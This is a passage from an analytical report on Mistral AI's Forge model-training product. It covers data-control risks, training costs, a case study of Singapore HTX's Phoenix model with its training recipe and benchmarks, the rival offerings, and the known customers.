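| Incident reports | Causes and effects of a leak | Documented in standard terms | An agreed form without client records |
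| Failed disks | Parts of the corpus or weights | Possible, if they go back to the manufacturer | Encryption; a right to keep and destroy them |

Embedded staff and synthetic data deserve the most attention because both can expose whole documents. The customer can avoid the risk from synthetic data by generating it with a model on its own machines. According to Mistral AI's documentation, Vibe can also work with a local model, so a customer that uses Vibe to manage experiments needn't send its instructions to a hosted model.

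The same documentation describes running agents and workflows on a customer's infrastructure "with Mistral orchestration", which means Mistral's servers still coordinate the work. It therefore explains how to encrypt data and remove personal details before they leave the customer's environment. Forge may not work this way. To check, a customer can block all outgoing connections and run a trial job on public documents, which will finish only if it doesn't depend on Mistral's servers.

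An air gap blocks automatic reports and live licence checks, but a person can still read a file or carry a drive out of the data centre. Salamanca's statement applies to a customer that runs Forge with its own staff, blocks outgoing connections and limits the audit clause. If a customer needs Mistral's scientists to prepare its data, they will probably see some of it.

### What the customer pays

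Besides the licence fee for Forge, an on-premises customer can pay Mistral for data services and forward-deployed scientists. Mistral hasn't published the amounts. Customers are directed to an expert on its product page, *Forge*, and to a private quote on the marketplace listing for the embedded team. Soon after the launch, Patience asked whether Mistral would charge by consumption or use more opaque enterprise contracts. Under Salamanca's outline, there is no charge for computing time on-premises, but the licence fee could still depend on cluster size. Mistral's terms for customers' machines list seats, pages and nodes (individual machines) as examples of usage limits, so a customer planning to expand has reason to ask whether a licence for four servers also covers eight.

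For a customer without GPUs, the hardware may cost more than anything it buys from Mistral. Suppose an eight-GPU server costs $300,000 and renting one GPU costs $3 an hour. Four servers would cost $1.2 million, enough to rent 32 GPUs continuously for about 17 months. Renting them for the week-long run on 10 billion tokens would cost about $16,000. Electricity, cooling and staff add to the cost of ownership, so buying makes financial sense only if the machines stay busy for years, perhaps by serving models between training runs.

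### Comparing the three places

Mistral AI's *Is le Chat Enterprise only SaaS* recommends the shared hosted version of the company's chat product for speed and cost efficiency, and the self-hosted version for the most control. Choosing where to train a model involves much the same trade-off, but with more money at stake.

| | Mistral's own clusters | Mistral Compute | On-premises |
|---|---|---|---|
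| Upfront cost | Low, since the customer pays for computing time | Low for hardware, though a reservation may commit the customer to later payments | High, unless the customer already owns enough GPUs |
| Speed of starting | Probably fastest if Mistral has free machines | Fast if capacity is available | Often months if the customer has to buy and install hardware |
| Spare capacity | Mistral may be able to add GPUs, and it carries the cost of idle ones | The customer can ask for more but pays for what it has reserved | The customer must buy more, and it carries the cost of idle machines |
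| Responsibility for security | Mostly Mistral | Shared, with more for the customer on bare-metal servers | Almost entirely the customer |

The last row can count against on-premises training. A regional hospital might have two system administrators, no one watching for intruders at night, and a training cluster on the same network as its office computers. Cleaning the corpus would gather years of patient records in one place, so an intruder who stole a single office password might reach more records than the hospital had ever kept together before. A specialist provider can spread the cost of guards, monitoring and security engineers across many customers.

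A customer's employee was the source of the 2024 Miqu leak, so Mistral's own weights can also leak from a customer's site. But attackers have broken into Mistral too, compromising one of its code-management systems in May 2026, according to TechRadar. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reports that no public evidence at the time confirmed that the files they offered for sale were genuine. Mistral AI's *Security advisories* also lists a March 2026 notice about access restrictions on files in its hosted Studio.

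Public bodies and shared services both suffer breaches. The CERT-EU briefing that covered the Mistral package also reported an attack, likely by a state, that exposed more than 600,000 entries from Lithuania's national registers. The same briefing reported that a criminal group claimed to have stolen data from Canvas, an online learning platform that schools and universities share. These cases don't establish which kind of site is safer on average.

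If a hospital can't keep the cluster on a separate network, install urgent fixes quickly and have someone respond to an alarm at night, its records would probably be safer on reserved machines at Mistral Compute, even though Mistral's administrators might be able to access them there. A bank or ministry that already runs a well-guarded data centre has much more to gain from training in-house.

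## A documented case: Singapore's Phoenix model

HTX, the Singaporean agency behind Phoenix, is a customer of that kind. It works under the home affairs ministry and builds systems for the Home Team: the police, the civil defence force, the prison service, immigration control and several smaller agencies. *The NGINE behind HTX’s AI ambitions* (Chew, 2025) reports that HTX opened its own GPU cluster, NGINE (Next Generation Infrastructure), at a classified location in August 2025.

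In April 2026, HTX and Mistral unveiled Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium, which has 123 billion weights and processes both images and text. Its predecessor, Phoenix 1.0 Small, has 24 billion weights and processes only text.

Mistral AI's *Mission‑focused AI* (2026) presents Phoenix as a Forge project. But the two organisations began working together in March 2025, a year before Forge went on sale, and the *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* doesn't mention the product. The developers probably used early versions of the tools that Mistral now sells as Forge. Phoenix is therefore better evidence for Mistral's training methods than for how easily a customer can install and run Forge today.

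### Why HTX wanted the knowledge in the weights

HTX engineer Wang Jia Le said in *HTXplains* (Giam, 2025) that models on the market would probably not understand the Home Team's jargon and procedures. For example, a firefighter researching something specific to Singapore's civil defence force would be unlikely to find it through a commercial chatbot. Many assistants fill such gaps by searching the web, but Phoenix can't because it is air-gapped.

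HTX also chose not to use retrieval, although a document store could sit behind the same air gap. Giam (2026) writes in *Meet Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium* that working without retrieval makes Phoenix's answers more accurate and more secure, but HTX has published no test of the accuracy claim.

Some knowledge is better trained into the model's weights. A model needs training to recognise an Electric Pump Ladder in a photograph or understand a message in Singlish, and software can't easily find the right document for a question the model has misunderstood. Legislation is better kept in a document store, because its exact wording matters and parliament can change it. An administrator can update a statute there within minutes, but an air-gapped model without a document store keeps the old law until someone retrains it.

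### The training recipe

The developers started from Mistral Medium 3.1 and trained it in five stages.

| Stage | Tokens | Computers | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 1 trillion | On-premises GB200 cluster | Regional languages and knowledge of Singapore |
| Long-context extension | 250 billion | Not stated | Handling long documents |
| Instruction tuning | About 16 billion | Largely a separate H100 cluster | Answering questions in conversation |
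| Domain training | About 22 billion | Largely the H100 cluster | Singapore's law, policy and local scenes |
| Preference training | 5 billion | Largely the H100 cluster | Clearer and safer answers |

In the first stage, 53% of the tokens came from multilingual text in 12 languages. By default, the developers used each source about once, but they repeated important sources such as Singapore's legislation up to four times, and some specialised collections more often. They reduced the share of broad web collections such as Common Crawl, which would otherwise have far outweighed the other sources.

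Training began on passages of 4,096 tokens, or perhaps 3,000 English words, because long passages take more computation to process. In the second stage, the developers extended the limit to 131,072 tokens, about the length of a book. They used YaRN, which rescales the signals a model uses to track each token's position so that it can handle longer passages than those in its earlier training.

Instruction tuning used distillation, with the larger Mistral Large 3 as the teacher. In ordinary training, a model learns only which token came next in the text. With distillation, it also learns the probabilities the larger model gave to every other token, which give it more information about each prediction. The long-context stage also used distillation.

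Domain training had two steps. The developers first trained the whole model, including the part that processes images, on a mixture of 30% captioned pictures and 70% text. They then froze the image-processing part, so that the model wouldn't lose what it had just learned from the pictures, and continued training on text alone.

In the last stage, the reward model estimated how likely one of Phoenix's answers was to be better than another. The weights changed only slightly for a 55% preference and more for a 95% preference. The developers stopped training early when test scores levelled off. They wanted to fix Phoenix's tendency to write without end, which still occurred in 3.8% of cases.

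Hardware failed a few times during the run. The developers had set aside at least one machine in each cluster to test new checkpoints and to replace a machine if it broke. A customer planning a similar run should budget for these spare machines.

### How much computing it took

The rule of six operations per weight for each token gives a simple formula:

operations = 6 × weights × tokens

To predict a token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic, or another four. For the first two stages, this gives:

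6 × 123 billion × 1.25 trillion ≈ 9.2 × 10²³ operations

Post-training had only about 43 billion tokens, so the same formula adds about 3%, not counting the work of the teacher and the reward model. The formula also leaves out the cost of relating the tokens in a passage to one another, which grows with the length of the passage. If that doubled the cost of the long-context stage, the total would rise by a fifth. (EU law ties some of a developer's duties to this total.)

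The developers don't give the number of GPUs or the length of the run, so converting operations into GPU-hours requires an assumption about speed. NVIDIA's *Hot Topics at Hot Chips* describes a GB200 rack as having 72 B200 GPUs, two in each of its 36 units. Each GPU can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. At 40% of that speed, or 10¹⁵ operations a second, the first two stages would take about 256,000 GPU-hours.

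| GB200 racks | GPUs | Days for the first two stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 148 |
| 4 | 288 | 37 |
| 16 | 1,152 | 9 |

At 30% of top speed the total would be about 342,000 GPU-hours, and at 50% about 205,000. Trial runs and restarts would add to these totals. Even at $3 per GPU-hour, a low price for chips of this generation, the main run would cost about $770,000.

That is modest for a government but too much for the smallest on-premises clusters. A bank with 32 H100s would need more than two years for the same run, so it would have to choose a smaller model, far less text or a lighter method such as LoRA.

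HTX's tests favoured running the finished model on groups of four B200s. Each group could serve 64 people at once at about 45 tokens a second per person. According to Giam, Phoenix had processed "millions of tokens" in Teammate, the Home Team's internal chatbot, by early June 2026. One group could generate ten million tokens in an hour, so early use seems to have been light.

### Strong on Singapore, weaker on science and mathematics

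The developers compared Phoenix with several open models. The 122-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 was the strongest of these overall. The first four tests in this table are the developers' own, and the other four are standard benchmarks. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Test | Phoenix before domain training | Finished Phoenix | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore law | 0.767 | 0.864 | 0.614 |
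| Singapore government and policy | 0.837 | 0.927 | 0.801 |
| Public safety vocabulary | 0.850 | 0.908 | 0.869 |
| Pictures of Singapore | 0.721 | 0.751 | 0.643 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | – | 0.591 | 0.866 |
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | – | 0.768 | 0.867 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | – | 0.500 | 0.956 |
| LiveCode (programming) | – | 0.324 | 0.428 |

Phoenix's 25-point lead on law is large enough to matter in daily work. Its lead is much smaller on public safety vocabulary, the knowledge closest to HTX's mission, where Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 0.889. Nemotron slightly beat Phoenix on questions about the police (0.915 to 0.910). Nemotron and two Qwen models all beat Phoenix on questions about the prison service.

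Outside Singapore's affairs, Qwen 3.5 does better than Phoenix. It scored higher on 14 of the developers' 16 general tests, all except reading comprehension in Malay and in Tamil. Qwen also needs only about a twelfth as much arithmetic to run as Phoenix, because it uses just 10 billion of its weights for each token. The developers describe Phoenix as "globally competitive" for its size, which is generous given that it trails Qwen by 27 points in science and 46 in mathematics.

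Mistral Medium 3.1 may have been just as weak at science and mathematics before it was trained on Singapore's material. The developers don't give its scores on GPQA Diamond or AIME, so these gaps don't prove that the training damaged the model. On some other tests, they do compare it with the instruction-tuned version of Phoenix. General knowledge was about the same, at 0.864 for Phoenix and 0.860 for the base model. Translation from English into Tamil improved from 27.7 to 36.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Mathematical reasoning about pictures fell from 0.738 to 0.661. These results suggest that Phoenix kept most of its general ability, with at least one clear loss.

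Domain training accounted for less than 2% of all tokens but added nearly ten points on law, nine on government, six on vocabulary and three on pictures. Before this training, Phoenix trailed Qwen 3.5 on public safety vocabulary. A small, carefully chosen corpus can evidently make a large difference, which is encouraging for organisations that can't train on a trillion tokens.

Some of that gain may come from the preference training that followed. The developers report the same scores, to four decimal places, on all four tests for the model right after domain training and for the finished model. A further 5 billion tokens of training would normally change at least one score, so the developers may have used one set of scores for both.

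They also don't report how the unmodified Mistral Medium 3.1 does on the Singapore tests. They write that continued pre-training brought clear gains on such tests, but give no figures. As a result, the benefit to HTX is hardest to judge for this stage, which used most of the computing. Mistral has since released Large 4, and moving Phoenix to that model would mean repeating much of the training. Before paying for that, a ministry would want to know how much of the improvement it could get from domain training alone.

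### No comparison with retrieval

In the Singapore tests, every model answered without web search or a document store. This matches the way HTX runs Phoenix, but it favours a model trained on Singapore's statutes over rivals that were not. An agency could install Qwen 3.5 on the same closed network, give it a searchable copy of the statutes and ask it the same questions. The developers tested neither that setup nor Phoenix with retrieval.

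Retrieval might close much of the 25-point gap on law, since a question about a statute usually contains words that help software find the relevant section. Indexing a country's legislation to test this would take a tiny fraction of 256,000 GPU-hours. Retrieval would probably help less with photographs of local landmarks or questions that draw on many documents.

One of the developers' own tests shows why this matters. They asked Phoenix to reproduce Singapore's statutes word for word from memory, and compared the distinct words in its answer with those in the real text:

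F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the statute, and R is the share of the statute's words that appear in the answer. Phoenix scored 0.619, well ahead of comparable open models. If P and R were equal, about 38% of the distinct words in its answer would be absent from the statute, and the same share of the statute's words would be missing from the answer. The measure also ignores word order, so a sentence with its conditions swapped could still get a perfect score. The developers warn that small changes in wording can alter a law's meaning. A document store is the better tool for quoting legislation.

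Phoenix also answers some questions that it should refuse. The developers tested it on a mix of ordinary questions and questions that nobody could answer without live data, private records or knowledge of the future. It correctly refused 73.6% of the unanswerable questions and hardly ever refused an answerable one. Giam's statement that Phoenix says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure is therefore too strong. HTX does tell officers to treat the model's output as a draft for a person to check.

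The developers also wrote the tests, which is a further reason for caution. They built the law test from statutes, and they trained Phoenix on question-and-answer pairs that other models had written from legal documents. Their filter for overlapping wording could miss a reworded question about the same section, so some of the gain on law may come from practice on very similar questions. That gain still helps an officer who asks about a known provision, but it is weak evidence of how Phoenix would apply the law to unfamiliar facts. An outside body could settle this fairly cheaply by testing Phoenix with its own questions.

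### What the case proves about data control

HTX presents NGINE as a guarantee that the Home Team's data "never leaves the agency's control during training or inference" (Giam, 2026, *Why sovereign AI is key to scaling public safety impact*). The published record supports part of this claim.

Much of the training text, including web pages, public legal and government documents, and replay data, was never secret. Mistral AI writes that HTX also refined the models on "proprietary data" but doesn't specify what that was. It could include the rewritten image captions and the Home Team knowledge bases from which the developers drew some of their test questions. It probably didn't include police case files, because the developers say Phoenix should refuse questions that require access to secure operational records.

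The run therefore shows that a public agency, with Mistral's help, can train a large model on a trillion tokens on-premises. It doesn't show how this would work with a confidential archive, where the agency would have to decide who may clean which files and what to do when someone's record has to be deleted. A bank training a model on loan files would face those problems from the start.

HTX's most sensitive material probably reaches Phoenix when officers use it. Chew reports that Teammate can process more highly classified data, and Mistral gives summarising incident reports as an example of how officers use such tools. The air gap protects the questions and documents that officers enter, so where Phoenix runs may matter more to HTX than where it was trained. Mistral states that the finished models run on NGINE.

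Mistral's staff were closely involved in the training. The technical report lists 27 core contributors, 19 from HTX and eight from Mistral. It doesn't specify what the eight could access or whether they worked at HTX's site. Mistral AI's account mentions "embedded AI expertise", including research scientists. The company generally works this way in the region. Geoff Soon, who heads its Asia-Pacific sales, told Ang (2026), in *Mistral opens Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore, betting on ‘sovereign AI’*, that more than 70% of its team there consists of forward-deployed engineers and scientists. He told Young (2026), in *Mistral AI opens regional HQ in Singapore, seeks to fill 200 roles*: "Scientists do the models, the engineers do the agentic capability."

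People who tune a training run normally look at logs, test answers and samples of the data, so Salamanca's statement that Mistral sees nothing when customers train on their own clusters may not hold for Phoenix. HTX may well have supervised that access tightly, but neither HTX nor Mistral has published the arrangements.

The developers used a larger language model to pick out keywords from the correct answers to their Home Team questions, and another to judge Phoenix's behaviour. They don't name either model or say where it ran. If another company hosted either one, part of HTX's test material left its premises, even though the training corpus stayed.

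### The two clusters and Microsoft's role

The technical report calls the GB200 cluster "on-premises" but doesn't name it. NGINE is the most likely candidate, since Chew wrote in August 2025 that HTX would soon use it to develop Phoenix further. HTX described NGINE as a B200 system, while the report refers to GB200s. A GB200 contains B200 GPUs, so both descriptions could refer to the same machines, but HTX could also have added a second system. The chips alone don't identify the site, because Mistral was also receiving GB200s in France from July 2025.

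Neither HTX nor Mistral has said where the H100 cluster was, who owned it or who administered it. This matters because post-training used the material HTX had done most to shape: the annotators' captions, the policy corpus and the rankings of good and bad answers. If a cloud provider owned the cluster, the on-premises part of the project covered the trillion tokens of mostly general text but not the more distinctive data.

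Microsoft is one possible provider. Under the contract that HTX (2025) announced that May, Mistral would supply expertise in training language models, and Microsoft would "anchor the technology platform and infrastructure". Microsoft would also help HTX fine-tune Phi-4-multimodal, a small Microsoft model, and build training software into HTX's platform. HTX doesn't explain whether "anchor" meant supplying machines, cloud capacity or engineers, and it doesn't name a site. Microsoft (2025) published the same text.

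The dates suggest that HTX first used computers other than NGINE. The May 2025 announcement describes Phoenix as already pre-trained, three months before NGINE officially opened. Those computers may have belonged to Microsoft, Mistral or someone else, though HTX may also have used NGINE before it officially opened.

The public record doesn't show whether Microsoft had any part in training Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium. Microsoft (2022) announced an agreement to build HTX a "sovereign cloud" on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft to develop sovereign cloud in Singapore* noted at the time that HTX hadn't disclosed the cloud's location or who would own and operate the equipment. In August 2025, HTX still listed such a cloud, by then called HEIDI, among the facilities it would open by 2027. The model's technical report lists no Microsoft contributors and doesn't mention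 the company's infrastructure.

Later versions of Phoenix may use a different mix of computers. In February 2026, HTX (2026) announced that RE:AI, a cloud service of the Singaporean telecoms group Singtel, would provide infrastructure for public safety AI. Two months later, HTX (2026) announced that Mistral would provide infrastructure for inference and fine-tuning, but did not specify whether this meant software or machines, or whose building they would run in. A ministry that wants to cite Phoenix as a precedent for keeping all its training data in-house would first need to ask HTX where the H100s were located.

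## Why commentators saw banks and public bodies as Forge's market

When Mistral launched Forge, many commentators had in mind customers like HTX, a public agency with sensitive data, its own computers and staff who can run them. They named banks about as often as public agencies. Much of this view came from Mistral, and the outside analysts who shared it also had serious doubts.

### Who made the case

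At the launch, Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, named three main groups of customers: governments that want models suited to their own culture, financial institutions under strict compliance rules, and manufacturers that need deep technical customisation. Salamanca added that some customers can't use rival training tools because those tools run only in the cloud. Both executives sell Forge, so their claims are a sales pitch, though they may be right.

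Journalists largely repeated this argument. VentureBeat wrote that the risks of giving data to an outside cloud service can rule out a purchase in defence, intelligence, financial services and healthcare. eWeek expected Forge to appeal to tightly regulated sectors, but it drew on VentureBeat's report, Mistral's website and a Computerworld article, so it is hardly an independent opinion.

Patience gave the fullest outside analysis, a week after the launch. He called Forge "a compelling package" for regulated EU industries such as financial services, healthcare and defence, because they could train models on their own data, in their own jurisdiction, with a supplier from outside the US. But he considered sovereignty "a necessary condition, not a sufficient one". Amazon, Google and OpenAI also isolate customers' data to some degree, so he thought Mistral would have to compete on model quality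 per dollar of computing.

Patience also listed the organisations that might need a custom model: those doing pharmaceutical research, semiconductor design, specialised legal analysis or defence work with classified data. Defence is the only sector he put in both groups. He gave no example of a bank that needs its own model. He thought good prompts or light fine-tuning were enough for customer service, the most popular use of generative AI in a Futurum survey.

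Futurum does paid research and advisory work for many technology companies, including some that Patience discusses, though he holds no shares in any of them. Those clients may include both Mistral and its rivals, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

Three more analysts, all from market research firms, spoke to the trade publication CIO for its article *Mistral launches Forge to help enterprises build their own AI models* (2026). Tulika Sheel of Kadence International thought that building models from scratch would remain realistic only for a few large companies with strong AI staff, big budgets and unusual data. She expected fine-tuning and retrieval to stay cheaper and more practical for most organisations. But she saw a place for Forge in highly regulated or specialised sectors that need full control, such as legal work, healthcare and financial analysis.

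Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research was the most favourable commentator. He argued that existing models fine-tuned for finance, law or healthcare don't offer the sovereignty that customers want, and that fully customised models can give more accurate answers than retrieval. The article includes no measurements to support the claim about accuracy.

Faisal Kawoosa, the founder of Techarc, thought companies were still working out what to do with AI. He expected them to experiment with Forge but did not foresee "any serious deployments for at least the next two years".

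Matt Asay made a broader case for Mistral in June 2026, in Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?*. He wrote that companies will eventually demand the same security, predictability and control from AI that they expect from other software, and that Mistral has an advantage in these areas. Asay disclosed that Mistral's new marketing chief, Brian Hall, had once hired him at Amazon's cloud division, AWS. He also admitted he hadn't thought about Mistral for a year before Hall joined it.

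### The argument in four premises

None of these commentators set out the whole argument, but together their remarks amount to this:

1. Local law limits where a bank's or public body's data may go, or who may handle it.
2. Rival services require the customer to upload that data.
3. Training on-premises with Forge avoids the upload.
4. These organisations gain enough from a custom model to pay for one.

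Whether the first premise holds depends on the law in each sector. The third premise holds for the files themselves, although Mistral's embedded scientists may still read some of them on site.

Even if the first three premises are true, they only give an organisation a reason to keep its data in-house. A bank could do that by running an ordinary open model alongside a document store in its own data centre, without training anything. The case for Forge therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, which the analysts doubted most.

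### Do rivals require an upload?

Salamanca told VentureBeat that with the competition "you actually need to upload your data". This was true of Forge's closest rival but not of every competitor.

That rival is Amazon's Nova Forge, which AWS announced in December 2025, three months before Mistral launched its own Forge. Customers continue training a partly trained Nova model on a mix of their data and Amazon's training data, which changes the model more deeply than ordinary fine-tuning. The training runs in Amazon's cloud, and customers use the finished model through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. They can't download the weights, so a bank that left Amazon would lose its model.

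But AWS also offers AI Factories, announced at the same event, which are AI computers that it installs and operates inside the customer's data centre. The data stays on the premises, though the customer lacks full control because Amazon's staff help run the machines.

Google Distributed Cloud offers stronger isolation. Its air-gapped version works without any connection to Google or the internet, and customers have been able to run Gemini models on it since 2025. A ministry can use Gemini there with its own documents, but Google keeps the weights closed and sells this as a way to run Gemini, not to retrain it.

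Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building with AI models, fine-tunes models in Microsoft's cloud. Early in 2026 Microsoft extended the local version so that customers could run large models, but not train them, on disconnected hardware. Microsoft is also one of Mistral's backers, and according to Technology Magazine's *Microsoft and Mistral to Boost European Sovereign AI*, the two have a multi-billion-dollar agreement on AI infrastructure in Europe.

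The Canadian company Cohere has the business most like Mistral's. It installs its models in customers' own data centres, including air-gapped ones, and customises them for large clients. A bank that wanted a supplier to work on its premises therefore had at least one alternative to Mistral.

Finally, an organisation can download an open-weight model and train it without Forge, renting GPUs if it has none. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers to run the infrastructure while customers write their own training code and turn open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi into "custom models you own". Customers have to upload their data, but they can take the weights away afterwards.

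The table compares what the companies offered around the time of Forge's launch. "Full training" here means changing all of a model's weights using a large body of text.

| Option | Full training | Training on the customer's site | Air-gapped use | Can the customer take the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Forge | Yes | Yes | Yes for finished models; less clear for training | Yes on-premises, but the licence governs their use |
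| Amazon Nova Forge | Yes, from partly trained Nova models | Not advertised | No | No |
| AWS AI Factories | Yes, with open models | Yes, on machines that AWS operates | Depends on the installation | Yes for open models, no for Nova |
| Google Distributed Cloud | Open models only | Open models only | Yes | Yes for open models, no for Gemini |
| Microsoft Foundry | Mainly fine-tuning | Not advertised | Yes, for running models | Yes for some open models, no for OpenAI's |
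| Cohere | By arrangement | By arrangement | Yes | Depends on the contract |
| Open-weight model without Forge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the model's licence |

These offers change quickly. In late November 2026, for instance, Google made new sovereign AI announcements in Brussels, which Patience covered for Futurum.

The second premise is more defensible in a narrower form. Few large suppliers sold a single package for the customer's machines that combined a base model, software to retrain the whole model and help from the supplier's own scientists. Salamanca said no competitor offered embedded scientists as part of a training platform.

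She also contrasted Forge's tested recipes with open-source tools, which she said provide only generic settings. That is overstated, because the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the data, code and recipes for its OLMo models. Still, a recipe for one model doesn't specify how much of its own text a bank should mix in or when it should stop training, and Mistral's scientists have experience with those decisions.

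An organisation working alone also has to choose a model it has the hardware to train. According to Franzen, Mistral Large 4 has a trillion weights. Retraining all of them, at 16 bytes per weight, would take 16 terabytes of memory, or at least 200 H100s. A model with 24 billion weights would fit on one server with eight H100s.

### Who uses Forge, and where they trained

Mistral's product page for Forge, *Build AI models that know your enterprise*, shows the logos of ASML, DSO, Ericsson, the European Space Agency and Reply. HTX is also a customer, and the Austrian Academy of Sciences probably is too.

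| Customer | Project | Where the training ran | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTX | Phoenix models for public safety | Partly on-premises; one cluster's location unknown | In use |
| DSO | Multilingual defence model | A shared development environment, location not named | First model finished, second phase under way |
| European Space Agency | EVE, a model for Earth science | Not named | Pilot with 350 users |
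| Austrian Academy of Sciences | Apollo, a model for Ancient Greek | Unnamed "European-based infrastructure" | Researchers can use it for gaps in texts |
| Ericsson | Translation of old code, 6G research | Not named | "Initial work" in May 2026 |
| ASML | Fault diagnosis, chip inspection | Not named | Early pilots in June 2026 |

DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's largest defence research organisation, wanted to train its own models from scratch so that it wouldn't depend on outside suppliers. Mistral's *Building sovereign defense AI* describes how DSO and Mistral developed a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. DSO had trained models for years but had no large-scale experience with this design, so it was buying expertise as well as software. The teams used tools that Mistral "later integrated into Forge", so this project, like Phoenix, began before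 the product existed. The finished model is meant for on-premises use, and the partners are now working on small models for autonomous systems in the field.

The space agency's project has the most detailed public record after Phoenix. *EVE* (Atrio, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-billion-weight model that researchers from the training organisation Pi School, Mistral and the agency built from Mistral Small 3.2. The researchers collected 5.3 billion tokens from scientific publishers and institutions, about a fifth of it proprietary text from the publisher Wiley. They used several language models to turn documents into training questions, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which runs only on cloud services, so at least some of the source text went to an outside model. That matters little for published science, but a bank using the same method would need to replace that step.

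Apollo is probably the project Salamanca described to VentureBeat, in which an unnamed public institution wanted to fill gaps in damaged manuscripts. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *AI cracks the code of papyrus* (2026) explains that Apollo is needed because scholars have catalogued barely 6% of the more than one million Greek papyri. The academy trained Apollo on about 600 million words of historical Greek. It worked with Mistral and Sail Reply, part of the Italian consulting group Reply, on infrastructure that Mistral (2026) describes only as secure and European. Reply's documented role here is helping to deliver the project, so its logo on the Forge page doesn't necessarily mean that it has a model for its own use.

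The timing of Apollo is a little unclear. Salamanca said in March that researchers were already using the manuscript model, but that same week Reply's *Austrian Academy of Sciences is developing the Ancient Greek AI “Apollo”* (2026) described a model still in development. Both could be true if researchers were using an early version.

Ericsson wants to translate old software written in an internal language that no general model was trained on. Salamanca said manual migration takes a year and each engineer needs six months of preparation. Ericsson calls itself a "design partner" for Mistral's customisation platform, which suggests it helps shape the product as well as using it. Mistral's *Ericsson applies advanced, customized AI to make networks smarter and more efficient* (2026) gives no results.

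ASML also invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025 (ASML, 2025) and received an 11% stake and a seat on Mistral's strategic committee (Bits&Chips, *ASML places €1.3B AI bet on Mistral*). Its use of Forge is therefore weaker evidence of demand than a purchase by an unconnected company would be. ASML (2026) describes early pilots that use error logs and service records to diagnose faults in its machines. Mistral's *#1 in Sovereign AI* now advertises that ASML identifies such errors 70% faster, but doesn't attribute the gain to Forge.

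ASML's chief executive gave the clearest reason for keeping data in-house, which was to protect trade secrets. He told the Dutch financial newspaper FD, in an interview titled *ASML CEO*, that ASML would never let its own or its customers' data leave the company, and that Mistral was willing to adapt its models on those terms. A bank could have the same motive for protecting its trading strategies, even where no law restricted that data.

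### Public bodies came, banks are harder to find

The commentators were right that public bodies would be a market for Forge, since they account for four of the six projects in the table. But the material these bodies are known to have used was mostly not secret. The space agency used scientific publications, the Austrian academy used historical Greek, and HTX used largely web pages and legal documents. DSO may have used classified material, but the only training data Mistral mentions is language content obtained through the national programme AI Singapore. These organisations wanted models for languages or subjects that general models handled badly. None of the four is documented to have trained on files that the law prevented it from uploading.

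Banks are much less visible than public bodies as Forge customers. In September 2026 Mistral's *Bringing customers to the frontier* listed 42 customer stories, eight labelled financial services and eight public sector. Two of the public-sector headlines, those for HTX and DSO, mention Forge, but none of the financial-services headlines do. They describe, for example, a chatbot at the Belgian bank Belfius and higher productivity at HSBC.

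Mistral claims on its homepage that Europe's three largest banks "trust Mistral" and that BNP Paribas has cut identity checks on new clients from weeks to days. A bank can get such results from Mistral's ordinary models, and the homepage doesn't link them to custom training. The strongest financial example remains Salamanca's unnamed hedge fund, which matches the only financial use on the Forge product page, research into trading strategies. Banks may have reasons not to publicise a custom model, so the absence of such models from Mistral's marketing doesn't prove that no bank has one.

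Manufacturers, the third group on Janiewicz's list, have become more prominent. In December 2026 Mistral announced that ten leading industrial companies had chosen it that year for engineering work. It also introduced a model that predicts how cars deform in a crash. Carmakers will be able to adapt the model through Forge using their own simulations. Großwald's *Airbus Partners With Mistral AI for Sovereign Models* reports that Airbus's agreement covers on-premises use for highly confidential and military work.

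Kawoosa's forecast runs until March 2028 and looks reasonable so far for ordinary corporate buyers. Ericsson and ASML, the two companies with the best-known projects, were doing initial work and pilots by the summer. If HTX counts as a serious deployment, it disproved the forecast within about two months, since Mistral AI reported in May 2026 that the Phoenix models were running on the agency's infrastructure. But HTX had a year's head start, and Kawoosa was talking about companies that were still deciding what to do with AI.

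### Retrieval as a cheaper alternative

Patience said companies had become dissatisfied with retrieval because it reduces invented answers without eliminating them, slows the system down, and takes more work to maintain as the document collection grows. He still thought most organisations need only a sufficiently accurate model with reliable access to their documents.

The difference in computing cost is large in relative terms. Suppose a bank has ten million pages, or about 5 billion tokens. To make them searchable by meaning, it could run each page once through a small model with 500 million weights, at two operations per weight for each token. Training a 24-billion-weight model on the same pages takes six:

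indexing: 2 × 0.5 billion × 5 billion = 5 × 10¹⁸ operations

training: 6 × 24 billion × 5 billion = 7.2 × 10²⁰ operations

On H100s running at 40% of their top speed, indexing takes about 3.5 GPU-hours and training about 500. At $3 per GPU-hour, the bank would pay roughly $10 for indexing and $1,500 for training. Retrieval also adds a little to the cost of every later question, because the model has to process the retrieved passages.

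A bank could easily afford either sum, but most of the cost of a custom model of this size comes from the work around the main training run. For EVE, the developers generated about 21 billion tokens of synthetic text, recruited 25 experts to help build the tests and merged checkpoints from ten training runs. A bank would have to repeat some of that work whenever it moved to a better base model, and it would also pay for Forge and perhaps for embedded scientists.

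Franzen reported that Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 GPUs for roughly two months. That is nearly 6 million GPU-hours, or about $17 million at the same price per GPU-hour, which supports Sheel's view that few companies will train a model from scratch.

Patience wanted Mistral to publish accuracy comparisons between models trained with Forge and general models with retrieval, and gave it two quarters. The Phoenix developers published no such comparison. The closest available evidence is in EVE, where Atrio and colleagues tested several models on Earth science questions both with and without source documents. These are some of the results, out of 100:

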